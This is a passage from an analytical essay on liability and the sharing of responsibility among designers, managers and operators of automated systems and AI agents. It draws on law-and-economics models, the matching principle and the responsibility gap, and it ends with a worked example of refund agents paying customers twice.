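| Strict liability of the deploying company | The company | Whether its use of the system caused the loss | Safety research that buyers cannot recognize |
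| Residual liability of the maker | The designer | The care of the company, its operator and the victims | Restraint in use, unless the designer charges for it |

Existing laws mix these rules, and none matches the last one. Guerra and colleagues proposed that a careless operator or victim should bear the loss, and that if both took due care, the maker should bear it even if its product had no defect.

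The proposal covers harm from a robot's decisions while a person has some control over it, such as when a surgical robot mistakes healthy tissue for a tumor. Ordinary product liability is enough if a self-driving car's brakes fail, because the same thing could have happened with a human driver. An operator could be careless by ignoring the robot's alerts, skipping maintenance, altering the software or using the robot outside its intended range.

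The main purpose is to give makers a reason to invest in safer decisions. In the model, doubling a maker's spending on research halves the remaining expected loss. The cost to society, in millions of dollars, is:

Total cost = r + A / r

Here r is the maker's spending on research, and A combines how much people use the robot, how likely accidents are and how much each one costs. If A is 4, spending $1 million leaves a loss of $4 million, for a total of $5 million. Spending $2 million leaves a loss of $2 million, for a total of $4 million. Spending $4 million leaves a loss of $1 million, which brings the total back to $5 million, so the best choice is $2 million. A maker that pays for the remaining accidents bears the whole total, so it chooses $2 million without a court having to work out the right amount. If it never paid for those accidents, it would not have this reason to spend anything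 on safety.

Under this rule, however, a careful company pays nothing for the remaining accidents, so it uses the robot too much. Guerra and colleagues suggested that makers could correct this by charging a usage fee. If customers run the robot for 10,000 hours a year and the remaining expected loss is $2 million, the fee would be $200 an hour. A company that gains only $50 from another hour would then leave the robot switched off.

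Makers would also have a reason to build recorders into their products, because proof that the operator was careless would free them from paying. Guerra and colleagues considered this an advantage, since makers can document an operator's mistakes more easily than victims can. But the rule would also give makers, who hold the best evidence, a strong interest in blaming the operator. If the maker decides what the recorder keeps, the records may include every alert the operator ignored but nothing about how confusing those alerts were. Courts would need independent access to the records to keep the rule from creating more moral crumple zones.

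The proposal has a more serious gap if "operator" means the person at the console. In the model, a careless operator frees the maker from liability, so outsiders who lost $100 million could collect only $200,000. Guerra and colleagues wrote that their rule's efficiency does not depend on the operator's assets, because the rule concerns harm caused by careful operators. But Shavell's model shows that an operator who can pay very little has little reason to be careful. The proposal works much better if the deploying company counts as the operator and is liable for its employee's carelessness.

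Guerra and colleagues acknowledged that no legal system uses the rule, so they could only theorize about how it would work. They later restated the proposal in *Robotic Torts* (2024). In *Liability or no liability*, Parisi considered extending the approach to other third parties.

### How well would the incentives work?

A maker that pays for accidents needs to know how customers use its product, but often it cannot find out. Charging by usage partly solves this problem. A carmaker can charge by the mile and an AI vendor by the action, but an agent's action may be drafting a memo or making a $50 million payment. If the vendor charges the same for both, careful users subsidize risky ones. The company running the agent knows much more about what is at stake, which is an argument for making it liable instead of the vendor.

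Guerra and colleagues replied that incentives pass more easily from makers to users than from users to makers. A maker can measure use and charge for it, while a buyer may be unable to tell which of two systems is safer. This is plausible for a small business choosing between two AI agents, but less convincing for a bank that can test software and demand a particular limit before signing the contract.

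Insurance can weaken any of these rules by paying the loss for the party that was supposed to prevent it. If the company in the example is fully insured and the insurer can verify that the limit is installed, a fair premium falls from $4 million to $1 million, so the company keeps its incentive to install it. If the insurer can't verify this, the premium is the same either way, and the company saves nothing by paying for the limit.

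Shavell observed that insurers can verify a physical safety device more easily than people's behavior. In his example, a utility worth $200 million that has to buy $1 billion of cover might spend less on inspections and training than it would if its own $200 million were at risk. Shavell (2005) similarly concluded in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* that compulsory policies tend to improve care only if insurers can observe it. An insurer can also leave part of each loss with the customer. In the example, the company would have to keep more than $33.3 million of the loss before the limit saved it money, which is too much for many companies.

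Courts face a similar difficulty when they judge the care taken in complex software, because they have little direct information about how much safety research would have been worthwhile. Strict liability avoids that question. Calabresi and Hirschoff favored a strict liability test based on the cheapest cost avoider over the usual weighing of costs and benefits in negligence cases. Eric Talley, by contrast, thinks reformed negligence rules could give the right incentives for self-driving cars, according to Guerra and colleagues.

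Negligence seems workable for simple precautions. A court does not need to understand a trading algorithm to see that a firm had a limit on order value in New York and none in London. It would find it much harder to decide whether a developer should have trained a model for another six months. Under residual liability, a court would not have to answer that second question, but it would still have to decide how much care to expect from an operator supervising software that few people understand.

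Some reasons to prevent losses do not depend on a court. An operator who is dismissed might lose $30,000 in pay on top of any savings. But if the company dismisses people only after a fault, extra care saves the operator just 0.2 percent of that pay, or $60 a year. Dismissal is a much stronger threat if the manager checks for carelessness itself, since a one-in-two chance of being caught makes the expected loss $15,000. That is still less than the $50,000 of effort in the example, so the company would have to pay for the extra time as well as threaten to dismiss operators who do not use it properly.

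Reputation can matter more for a company. If the fault would cost it $50 million in lost business, the limit saves $1.5 million a year in expected losses, which is more than the limit costs, even if no court ever makes the company pay. But a company may lose little business if its customers are not the people it harms, or if early news reports blame the operator, since customers may then never learn that a missing limit made the mistake so expensive.

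## What should designers, managers and operators each answer for?

A rule that gives someone a strong incentive to prevent a loss can still be unfair if that person could not have prevented it. An operator facing 500 new alarms in a minute may have no chance of finding the right one, however strong the incentive. A fair division of responsibility therefore depends on what the designer, manager and operator can each do, which depends on how they share the work.

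### How designers and operators share decisions

In *Decision Support in Supervisory Control of High-Risk Industrial Systems* (1987), Jens Rasmussen and L. P. Goodstein of Denmark's Risø National Laboratory described supervisory control as the work of a team made up of the designer, the automatic control system and the operators. The designer takes part in advance, through decisions built into the automatic system and the operators' training. Because no designer can foresee every disturbance, the designer also needs a representative on site. An operator who handles an unusual fault is in effect completing the design for that situation.

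The team can divide its work by goal. The designer of a power plant might be responsible for protecting it, by building in an automatic shutdown, while the operators keep it running within the limits the shutdown allows. Neither needs the other's data to do this, so it is clear who is responsible for what.

Designers are seldom fully confident in their automatic protection, so they also tell operators to check that it works and to step in if it doesn't. Designers and operators then share one decision. If the plant starts to shut down and the operators suspect a faulty sensor, they must either trust the designer's decision or override it. Rasmussen and Goodstein noted that safety analysts had great difficulty predicting when operators would override a safety action by mistake.

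The team can also split a single task into stages. The designer analyzes typical accidents beforehand, such as a small or large loss of coolant, and writes a procedure for each. The operators then identify the accident and look up its procedure. This split leaves responsibility unclear from the start, because real accidents vary more than the designer's categories and the available equipment depends on what is under repair that day. Operators who follow the procedure as an order may do the wrong thing, while those who adapt it take over a decision that the designer seemed to have made. Rasmussen and Goodstein concluded that operators should treat such procedures as recommended practice and adapt them to the situation.

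The wording of a message affects who has authority. "The water level is falling" leaves the decision to the operator, but "Start pump B" does not. If a company words its messages as orders and later describes them as advice, it has not made the operators' job clear.

### Why operators need to know the reasons for a design

Suppose an interlock, a device that blocks unsafe actions, keeps a valve closed while a tank is hot. An operator could sensibly override it to prevent an explosion if the designer added it to protect a $500 seal. But if the designer added it because the tank's contents ignite in air, overriding it could cause an explosion. An operator who knows only how the interlock works cannot tell which reason applies.

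Rasmussen and Goodstein found that manuals usually explained how equipment worked but seldom why the designer had chosen it. Operators of a small system can learn the reasons from daily experience, but many safeguards in a large plant exist for events that nobody on duty has ever seen. Suppliers often struggled to answer questions about their own designs because the engineer who knew had changed jobs, so someone had to search the minutes of old project meetings.

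*Behind Human Error*, a book on accidents by the engineer David Woods and colleagues, describes an experiment by Smith and Goodman that supports the case for explanations. People assembling an electrical circuit made more mistakes when they had only a list of steps than when the instructions also explained the circuit's structure and function. Assembling a circuit is much simpler than managing a reactor accident, but an operator who has to adapt a procedure needs the same kind of explanation.

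Rasmussen and Goodstein wanted designers to give operators the models and computing tools to analyze a fault themselves, rather than try to write a response for every possible event. But they accepted automatic protection where people could not react in time or the consequences were too serious. A designer who provides a stop control without explaining the reasons for the safeguards around it should answer for some of the mistakes operators make with it.

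### The matching principle

Under the matching principle, a party should answer only for what it had the knowledge, authority, time and means to affect. An operator who sees a fault lacks authority if stopping the machine requires a manager's permission, time if there is only half a second to act, and means if the stop button doesn't work.

*Behind Human Error* describes a nuclear plant, studied by the researcher Larry Hirschhorn, where workers faced a responsibility-authority double bind, meaning they had a duty without the authority to carry it out. After the accident at Three Mile Island, US regulators encouraged plants to write more detailed procedures, and this plant's managers required workers to follow every procedure word for word. But the procedures were incomplete and sometimes contradicted one another. Workers could be at fault for the result if they followed a bad procedure, but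 departing from it broke the rule. Regulators could fine licensed workers personally for errors.

Workers could ask for a change to a procedure, but the process was slow. One worker said they coped by "doing what the boss wanted, not what he said". This kept the plant working, but the managers' written rules no longer described how people did their jobs. If something went wrong, managers could cite a procedure that everyone had been quietly ignoring.

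A computer that gives advice can create the same problem. Woods and colleagues discussed expert systems that prompted the operator for data, diagnosed the fault and recommended a response. The operator was still responsible for the result but had little control over the diagnosis. With hindsight, an inquiry could blame the operator for rejecting good advice, for following bad advice, or for failing to solve the problem alone after correctly distrusting the advice. Someone who approves an AI agent's actions can be blamed in the same three ways.

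According to the book, the limited research on separating authority from responsibility has consistently found that organizations that did so coped worse with surprises beyond their planned routines. Matching the two therefore has a practical advantage as well as being fair.

Researchers who study automated vehicles have extended the principle to ability, which includes skill and resources such as time. They hold that nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. An untrained operator with the power to override a safety system, for example, would have more authority than ability. Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues connected the same concepts to accountability in *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*.

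If the matching principle were taken literally, a manager who never read a safety report could avoid responsibility by claiming ignorance. The principle therefore has to cover what a party could reasonably have found out. It also has to count time the party had but wasted, as the safety driver in Tempe did by looking away from the road.

### Should the division change with the situation?

A fixed rule that the human always has the final say can conflict with the matching principle when there is too little time to act. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, examined a driver who fails to brake when the car in front suddenly slows down. A computer can either warn the driver or apply the brakes itself. Its chance of preventing the accident is:

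With a warning: P(detects the danger) × P(detects that the driver is not braking) × P(driver responds in time)

With automatic braking: P(detects the danger) × P(detects that the driver is not braking)

Suppose the computer detects 95 percent of dangers and recognizes 98 percent of drivers who are not braking, and 80 percent of drivers respond to the warning in time. The warning prevents 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.8, or about 74 percent, of the accidents. Automatic braking doesn't depend on the driver's response, so it prevents 0.95 × 0.98, or about 93 percent.

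Automatic braking also makes false alarms more serious, because unnecessary braking could cause the car behind to hit the driver's car, whereas an unnecessary warning is just annoying. In every 10 real emergencies, automatic braking would prevent about 1.9 more accidents than warnings would. If there were also 10 false alarms for every 10 real emergencies, automatic braking would be worthwhile if the false alarms caused less harm than those 1.9 accidents.

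Inagaki and Sheridan concluded that a machine may sometimes need to take control without a person's permission. They also questioned whether it was wise to blame people who had almost no time to act just because they formally had full authority. Earlier probability calculations for large industrial systems similarly supported shifting responsibility between person and computer as conditions changed. These calculations accounted for how fast the process changed and for operators who distrusted warnings or misunderstood the situation.

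If a car's computer takes over braking, the designer should answer for when it brakes and how often it brakes unnecessarily. The driver still answers for choosing a safe speed and for any braking that isn't automated. But this division has to be clear before an emergency, because a driver who has to work out who is in control while the car is skidding loses the time that automatic braking was supposed to save.

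### Should the supervisor or the manager answer first?

One alternative is to make the supervisor answer for everything, much as a ship's master traditionally answers for whatever happens on board. Victims and investigators then know whom to ask, and the supervisor cannot blame a subordinate or a machine. The rule suits a master who can delay the voyage, change course and give orders to everyone aboard, but it suits a supervisor of AI agents much less well if someone else chose the agents, set their permissions and decided how many one person should watch.

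Holding commanders responsible can also affect their decisions in unintended ways. In 1987, an Iraqi aircraft hit the US Navy frigate *Stark* with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The captain had not fired on the aircraft, and he lost his command. The next year, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard, and its captain kept his command. *Behind Human Error* cites the difference in treatment as an implicit but clear message to other commanders. They could easily have concluded that holding fire was worse for their careers than firing by mistake.

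Another possibility is to hold the managers who chose the system responsible first. They act earlier than the operator and control more of the conditions, including staffing, workload and the authority to stop the system. Managers could have added an order limit at Citigroup, or a second employee at Uber, long before the person on duty made a mistake.

But managers do not know everything designers know, and operators can be careless even with good equipment and plenty of time. Managers who expect blame may also protect themselves by writing stricter procedures, which can put operators in the double bind Hirschhorn described.

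Requiring managers to explain first makes more sense than assuming that they are to blame. They would have to show that the operator had the knowledge, authority, time and means to prevent the loss. If managers could show this, the operator would have to explain how he or she had used them. If managers had lacked essential information because the vendor withheld it, the designer would have to answer for that. This order would reduce the risk of a moral crumple zone, since an inquiry would examine the operator's working conditions before judging the operator.

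### Can anyone answer for a machine that learns?

The matching principle implies that if nobody has enough control over a machine, nobody is responsible for what it does. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that people already lacked enough control over some machines that learn while in use.

Traditionally, the operator is responsible when a machine works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible when it doesn't. The operator can control the machine because the manual explains what it will do. In Matthias's example, someone who burns down their house through normal use of a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

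A manual cannot fully describe a machine that changes its own behavior. Matthias imagined an office elevator that learns from the building's traffic and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting and a large sum of money is lost. The building's staff did not tell the elevator to ignore that floor, and the manufacturer could not have predicted what it would learn. Because it learns by trial and error, some errors are unavoidable. Matthias concluded that society had to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap.

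His argument shows that nobody controlled that particular wait, but the designer could still have limited how long any wait could last. Even without knowing what the machine would learn, the designer could have added a rule that sends an elevator to anyone who has waited five minutes. The designer can therefore answer for leaving it out.

Matthias discussed a program that looks for lung cancer where no experienced pathologist is available. Its programmers chose to miss as few cancers as possible, which meant more false alarms. A healthy patient could receive a frightening diagnosis even though everyone had made reasonable choices. The programmers can explain their choice, but it may be unfair to blame them for this patient's distress. Matthias noted that society often uses taxes and insurance to spread the cost of accidents that are no one's fault.

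Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) divided the responsibility gap into four problems. There may be nobody to blame, nobody who can explain a decision to the people it affects, nobody who answers to the public, or nobody who recognizes a duty to prevent harm. A company could solve the last three by giving people clear duties and keeping good records, even if nobody deserved blame for a particular accident.

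### Control without watching every action

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven's theory of meaningful human control is another reply to Matthias. As Baum and colleagues explain it, the theory sets two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system's behavior to change when the relevant people's reasons change. Tracing requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to understand what it can do and to be in a position to take moral responsibility for it.

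Tracking can fail even if each action looks sensible. Baum and colleagues described an agent that declines meetings for the head of a research group. It has a good reason each time, but over a week it mostly turns away students who need supervision, because their requests arrive at short notice. The researcher cares about teaching them, so the agent fails to track one of her most important reasons. She could notice this by reviewing the week's refusals together, but probably not by approving them one at a time.

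The theory requires someone to understand the system well enough to answer for it, but not to predict or approve every action. A company that buys an agent built on a model it knows little about may struggle to meet this requirement. Tracing therefore depends on what the vendor discloses as well as on whom the company puts in charge.

Baum and colleagues hold whoever sets an agent's rules responsible, even if that person is not at fault. They mean that this person is answerable, and so owes the people affected an explanation. The researcher might justify her rules by showing that they were right, or admit that they had a gap but offer an excuse, such as having had no reasonable way to discover it. She deserves blame only if she can do neither.

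The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people cannot answer for harm they had no opportunity to avoid. Baum and colleagues adopted a reply from their co-author Maximilian Kiener, who distinguishes two kinds of opportunity. The researcher may have had no chance to stop a particular message from revealing unpublished work, but she had an earlier chance to take precautions against that type of harm, for example by restricting the files the agent could send.

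This account fits the matching principle if "answer for" means explaining and justifying one's precautions, but conflicts with it if the phrase means being punished despite having taken every reasonable precaution. Baum and colleagues left open who should pay compensation, so their argument does not make the researcher liable for the loss.

Baum and colleagues limited their account to one person supervising one or more agents, and wrote that it would need further work to cover supervision shared by several people or carried out by an institution. That is a serious limit for most companies, where managers and operators share the work. Baum and colleagues also warned that detailed rules and regular reviews could become "oversight theatre" that gives a false impression of control.

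A different response is to make the machine itself a defendant. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) pointed to maritime law, which allows a court to seize and sell a ship when its owner is hard to reach. They suggested that courts could seize the money of an AI agent whose owner had died or could not be identified. This might help victims if the agent had enough money, but a company could misuse the idea by giving a risky agent very little money and calling the agent responsible. There is much less reason to treat an agent as a separate defendant when its owner is known.

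### The problem of many hands

Helen Nissenbaum's "problem of many hands" is an objection to sharing responsibility at all. When many people contribute to a computer system, each can blame someone else when it fails. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, people expect an explanation when something goes wrong, but responsibility is harder to assign in more complex systems.

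The matching principle could make this worse. Suppose a designer leaves a log slightly unclear, a manager sets a spending limit slightly too high and an operator checks slightly too few payments. Each choice is defensible, and none would have caused a large loss alone. If each person answers only for their own small contribution, nobody may answer for their combined effect.

Baum and colleagues argued that holding one party responsible does not make another less responsible. If a user set poor rules and a vendor's software failed to follow them, both the user and the vendor can owe a full explanation. This works for explanations and moral criticism but not for compensation, because victims should not be paid twice for the same loss.

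Designers, managers and operators are each fully responsible for their own part, but someone should also check how the parts fit together. In most companies, that should be the manager, who chooses the vendor, sets the operator's workload and can ask both for information. The designer may serve hundreds of customers and know little about any one company's staffing, while the operator may never see the contract. If the system crosses company boundaries, as in the Iberian blackout, there may be no single manager who can do this. The companies then need an agreement that gives someone access to the necessary records and authority to investigate.

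### An example with 50 refund agents

Suppose an online retailer buys 50 software agents from a vendor to decide on refunds, and one employee supervises them. Each agent issues 20 refunds an hour, averaging $40, so together they issue 1,000 refunds an hour, worth $40,000.

Each agent asks for help once every two hours, and a request takes the operator a minute. The operator therefore handles 25 requests an hour, which takes 25 minutes. The operator also spends 30 minutes of each hour checking a random sample of 60 refunds, at 30 seconds each. This leaves 5 minutes for anything else. If the agents asked for help twice as often, the operator would have time to check only 20 refunds an hour. Someone other than the operator has to answer for that change in workload.

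The retailer and the vendor could divide the duties as follows:

| Duty | Designer | Manager | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending limits | Build limits on each refund and on the hourly total, and make the agents stop if either is missing | Set the limits at $200 a refund and $60,000 an hour, and review them regularly | Lower a limit when something looks wrong, but never raise one alone |
| Logs | Record each payment, the evidence for it and any earlier refund on the same order | Keep the logs and give the operator access to them | Record the reason for each intervention |
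| Agents per person | Report how often agents ask for help and how long requests take | Choose the number and reduce it if checks fall behind | Report when there is too little time for the checks |
| Authority to stop | Build one control that stops all 50 agents and saves unfinished requests | Let the operator use it on suspicion, without asking and without a penalty for a false alarm | Stop the agents first and look for the cause afterwards |
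| Training | Explain what each safeguard is for and what it cannot detect | Provide paid time to practice stopping and restarting the agents | Practice, and ask about anything unclear |
| Checking | Test the agents before release and after every update | Set the size of the sample and make sure someone compares total refunds with total returns every day | Check the sample properly |
| Reporting | Warn every customer about known faults | Pass reports to the vendor and make sure someone acts on them | Report unusual refunds promptly |

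The designer controls how the safeguards work and so answers for their quality. The manager decides how much money and work one person supervises and answers for that decision. The operator has the narrower job of checking the sample, responding to requests and stopping the agents when something looks wrong. The operator does not have to guarantee that every refund is correct, because reading all 1,000 refunds from one hour of the agents' work would take more than eight hours.

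The manager has more reason to choose the limits carefully if losses count against the manager's own budget.

### A fault nobody foresaw

Now suppose a payment company that handles 30 percent of the refunds starts sending the message "accepted" instead of "complete" after a successful payment. Nobody at the retailer or the vendor expected the change. The agents treat "accepted" as a failure and pay each affected customer a second time.

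The agents now pay 1,300 refunds an hour, and 300 of them are duplicates. The retailer loses an extra $12,000 an hour, or $200 a minute. Neither limit stops the agents, because each refund is still about $40 and the hourly total is only $52,000. If the operator checks one refund a minute and the log shows earlier refunds on the same order, the operator will find a duplicate after about four minutes on average. If the operator stops the agents within 10 minutes, the retailer loses at most about $2,000.

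If the log does not show earlier refunds, each duplicate looks like an ordinary payment, so the operator could check every item in the sample carefully and still find nothing wrong. If nobody discovers the fault until the end of an eight-hour day, the loss is $96,000. Under the matching principle, the operator does not answer for missing the duplicates, because the operator had no reasonable way to recognize them.

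The designer has to explain why the agents could pay twice for the same order. The designer could have prevented this without predicting the new message, because payment software commonly gives each payment a unique reference so that a repeated instruction has no effect. Leaving out such a basic safeguard would be hard to excuse.

The manager has to explain the $60,000 limit. A limit of $50,000 would have stopped the agents after about 58 minutes, but it would also have stopped them whenever normal refunds rose by more than 25 percent, so the manager may have had a good reason for the higher limit. It would be harder to justify having nobody compare refunds with returns at the close of the day.

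The workload could also change who answers for part of the loss. Suppose that for a month the agents had been sending the operator twice as many requests for help, so the operator could check only 20 payments an hour. Finding a duplicate would then take about 13 minutes on average, up from four. If the operator had reported the problem and the manager had done nothing, the manager should answer for the extra nine minutes, which cost the retailer about $1,800. If the operator had skipped the checks without telling anyone, the operator would have more to explain.

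The operator needs the authority to stop refunds as soon as they find the first duplicate. A rule that allowed a stop only after the $60,000 limit was reached would force the operator to choose between letting the loss continue and risking a penalty for breaking the rule. Allowing a stop on suspicion avoids this. A half-hour false alarm would delay about 500 refunds, which would do little harm if customers still received their money that day.

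The table has no column for the payment company, which changed its message without warning. The retailer may be able to recover some of the loss if its contract with the company required notice of such changes. The retailer also needs someone to watch for changes in outside services, a duty the original table left out. The manager should answer for that duty until someone with enough time and access has agreed to take it on.
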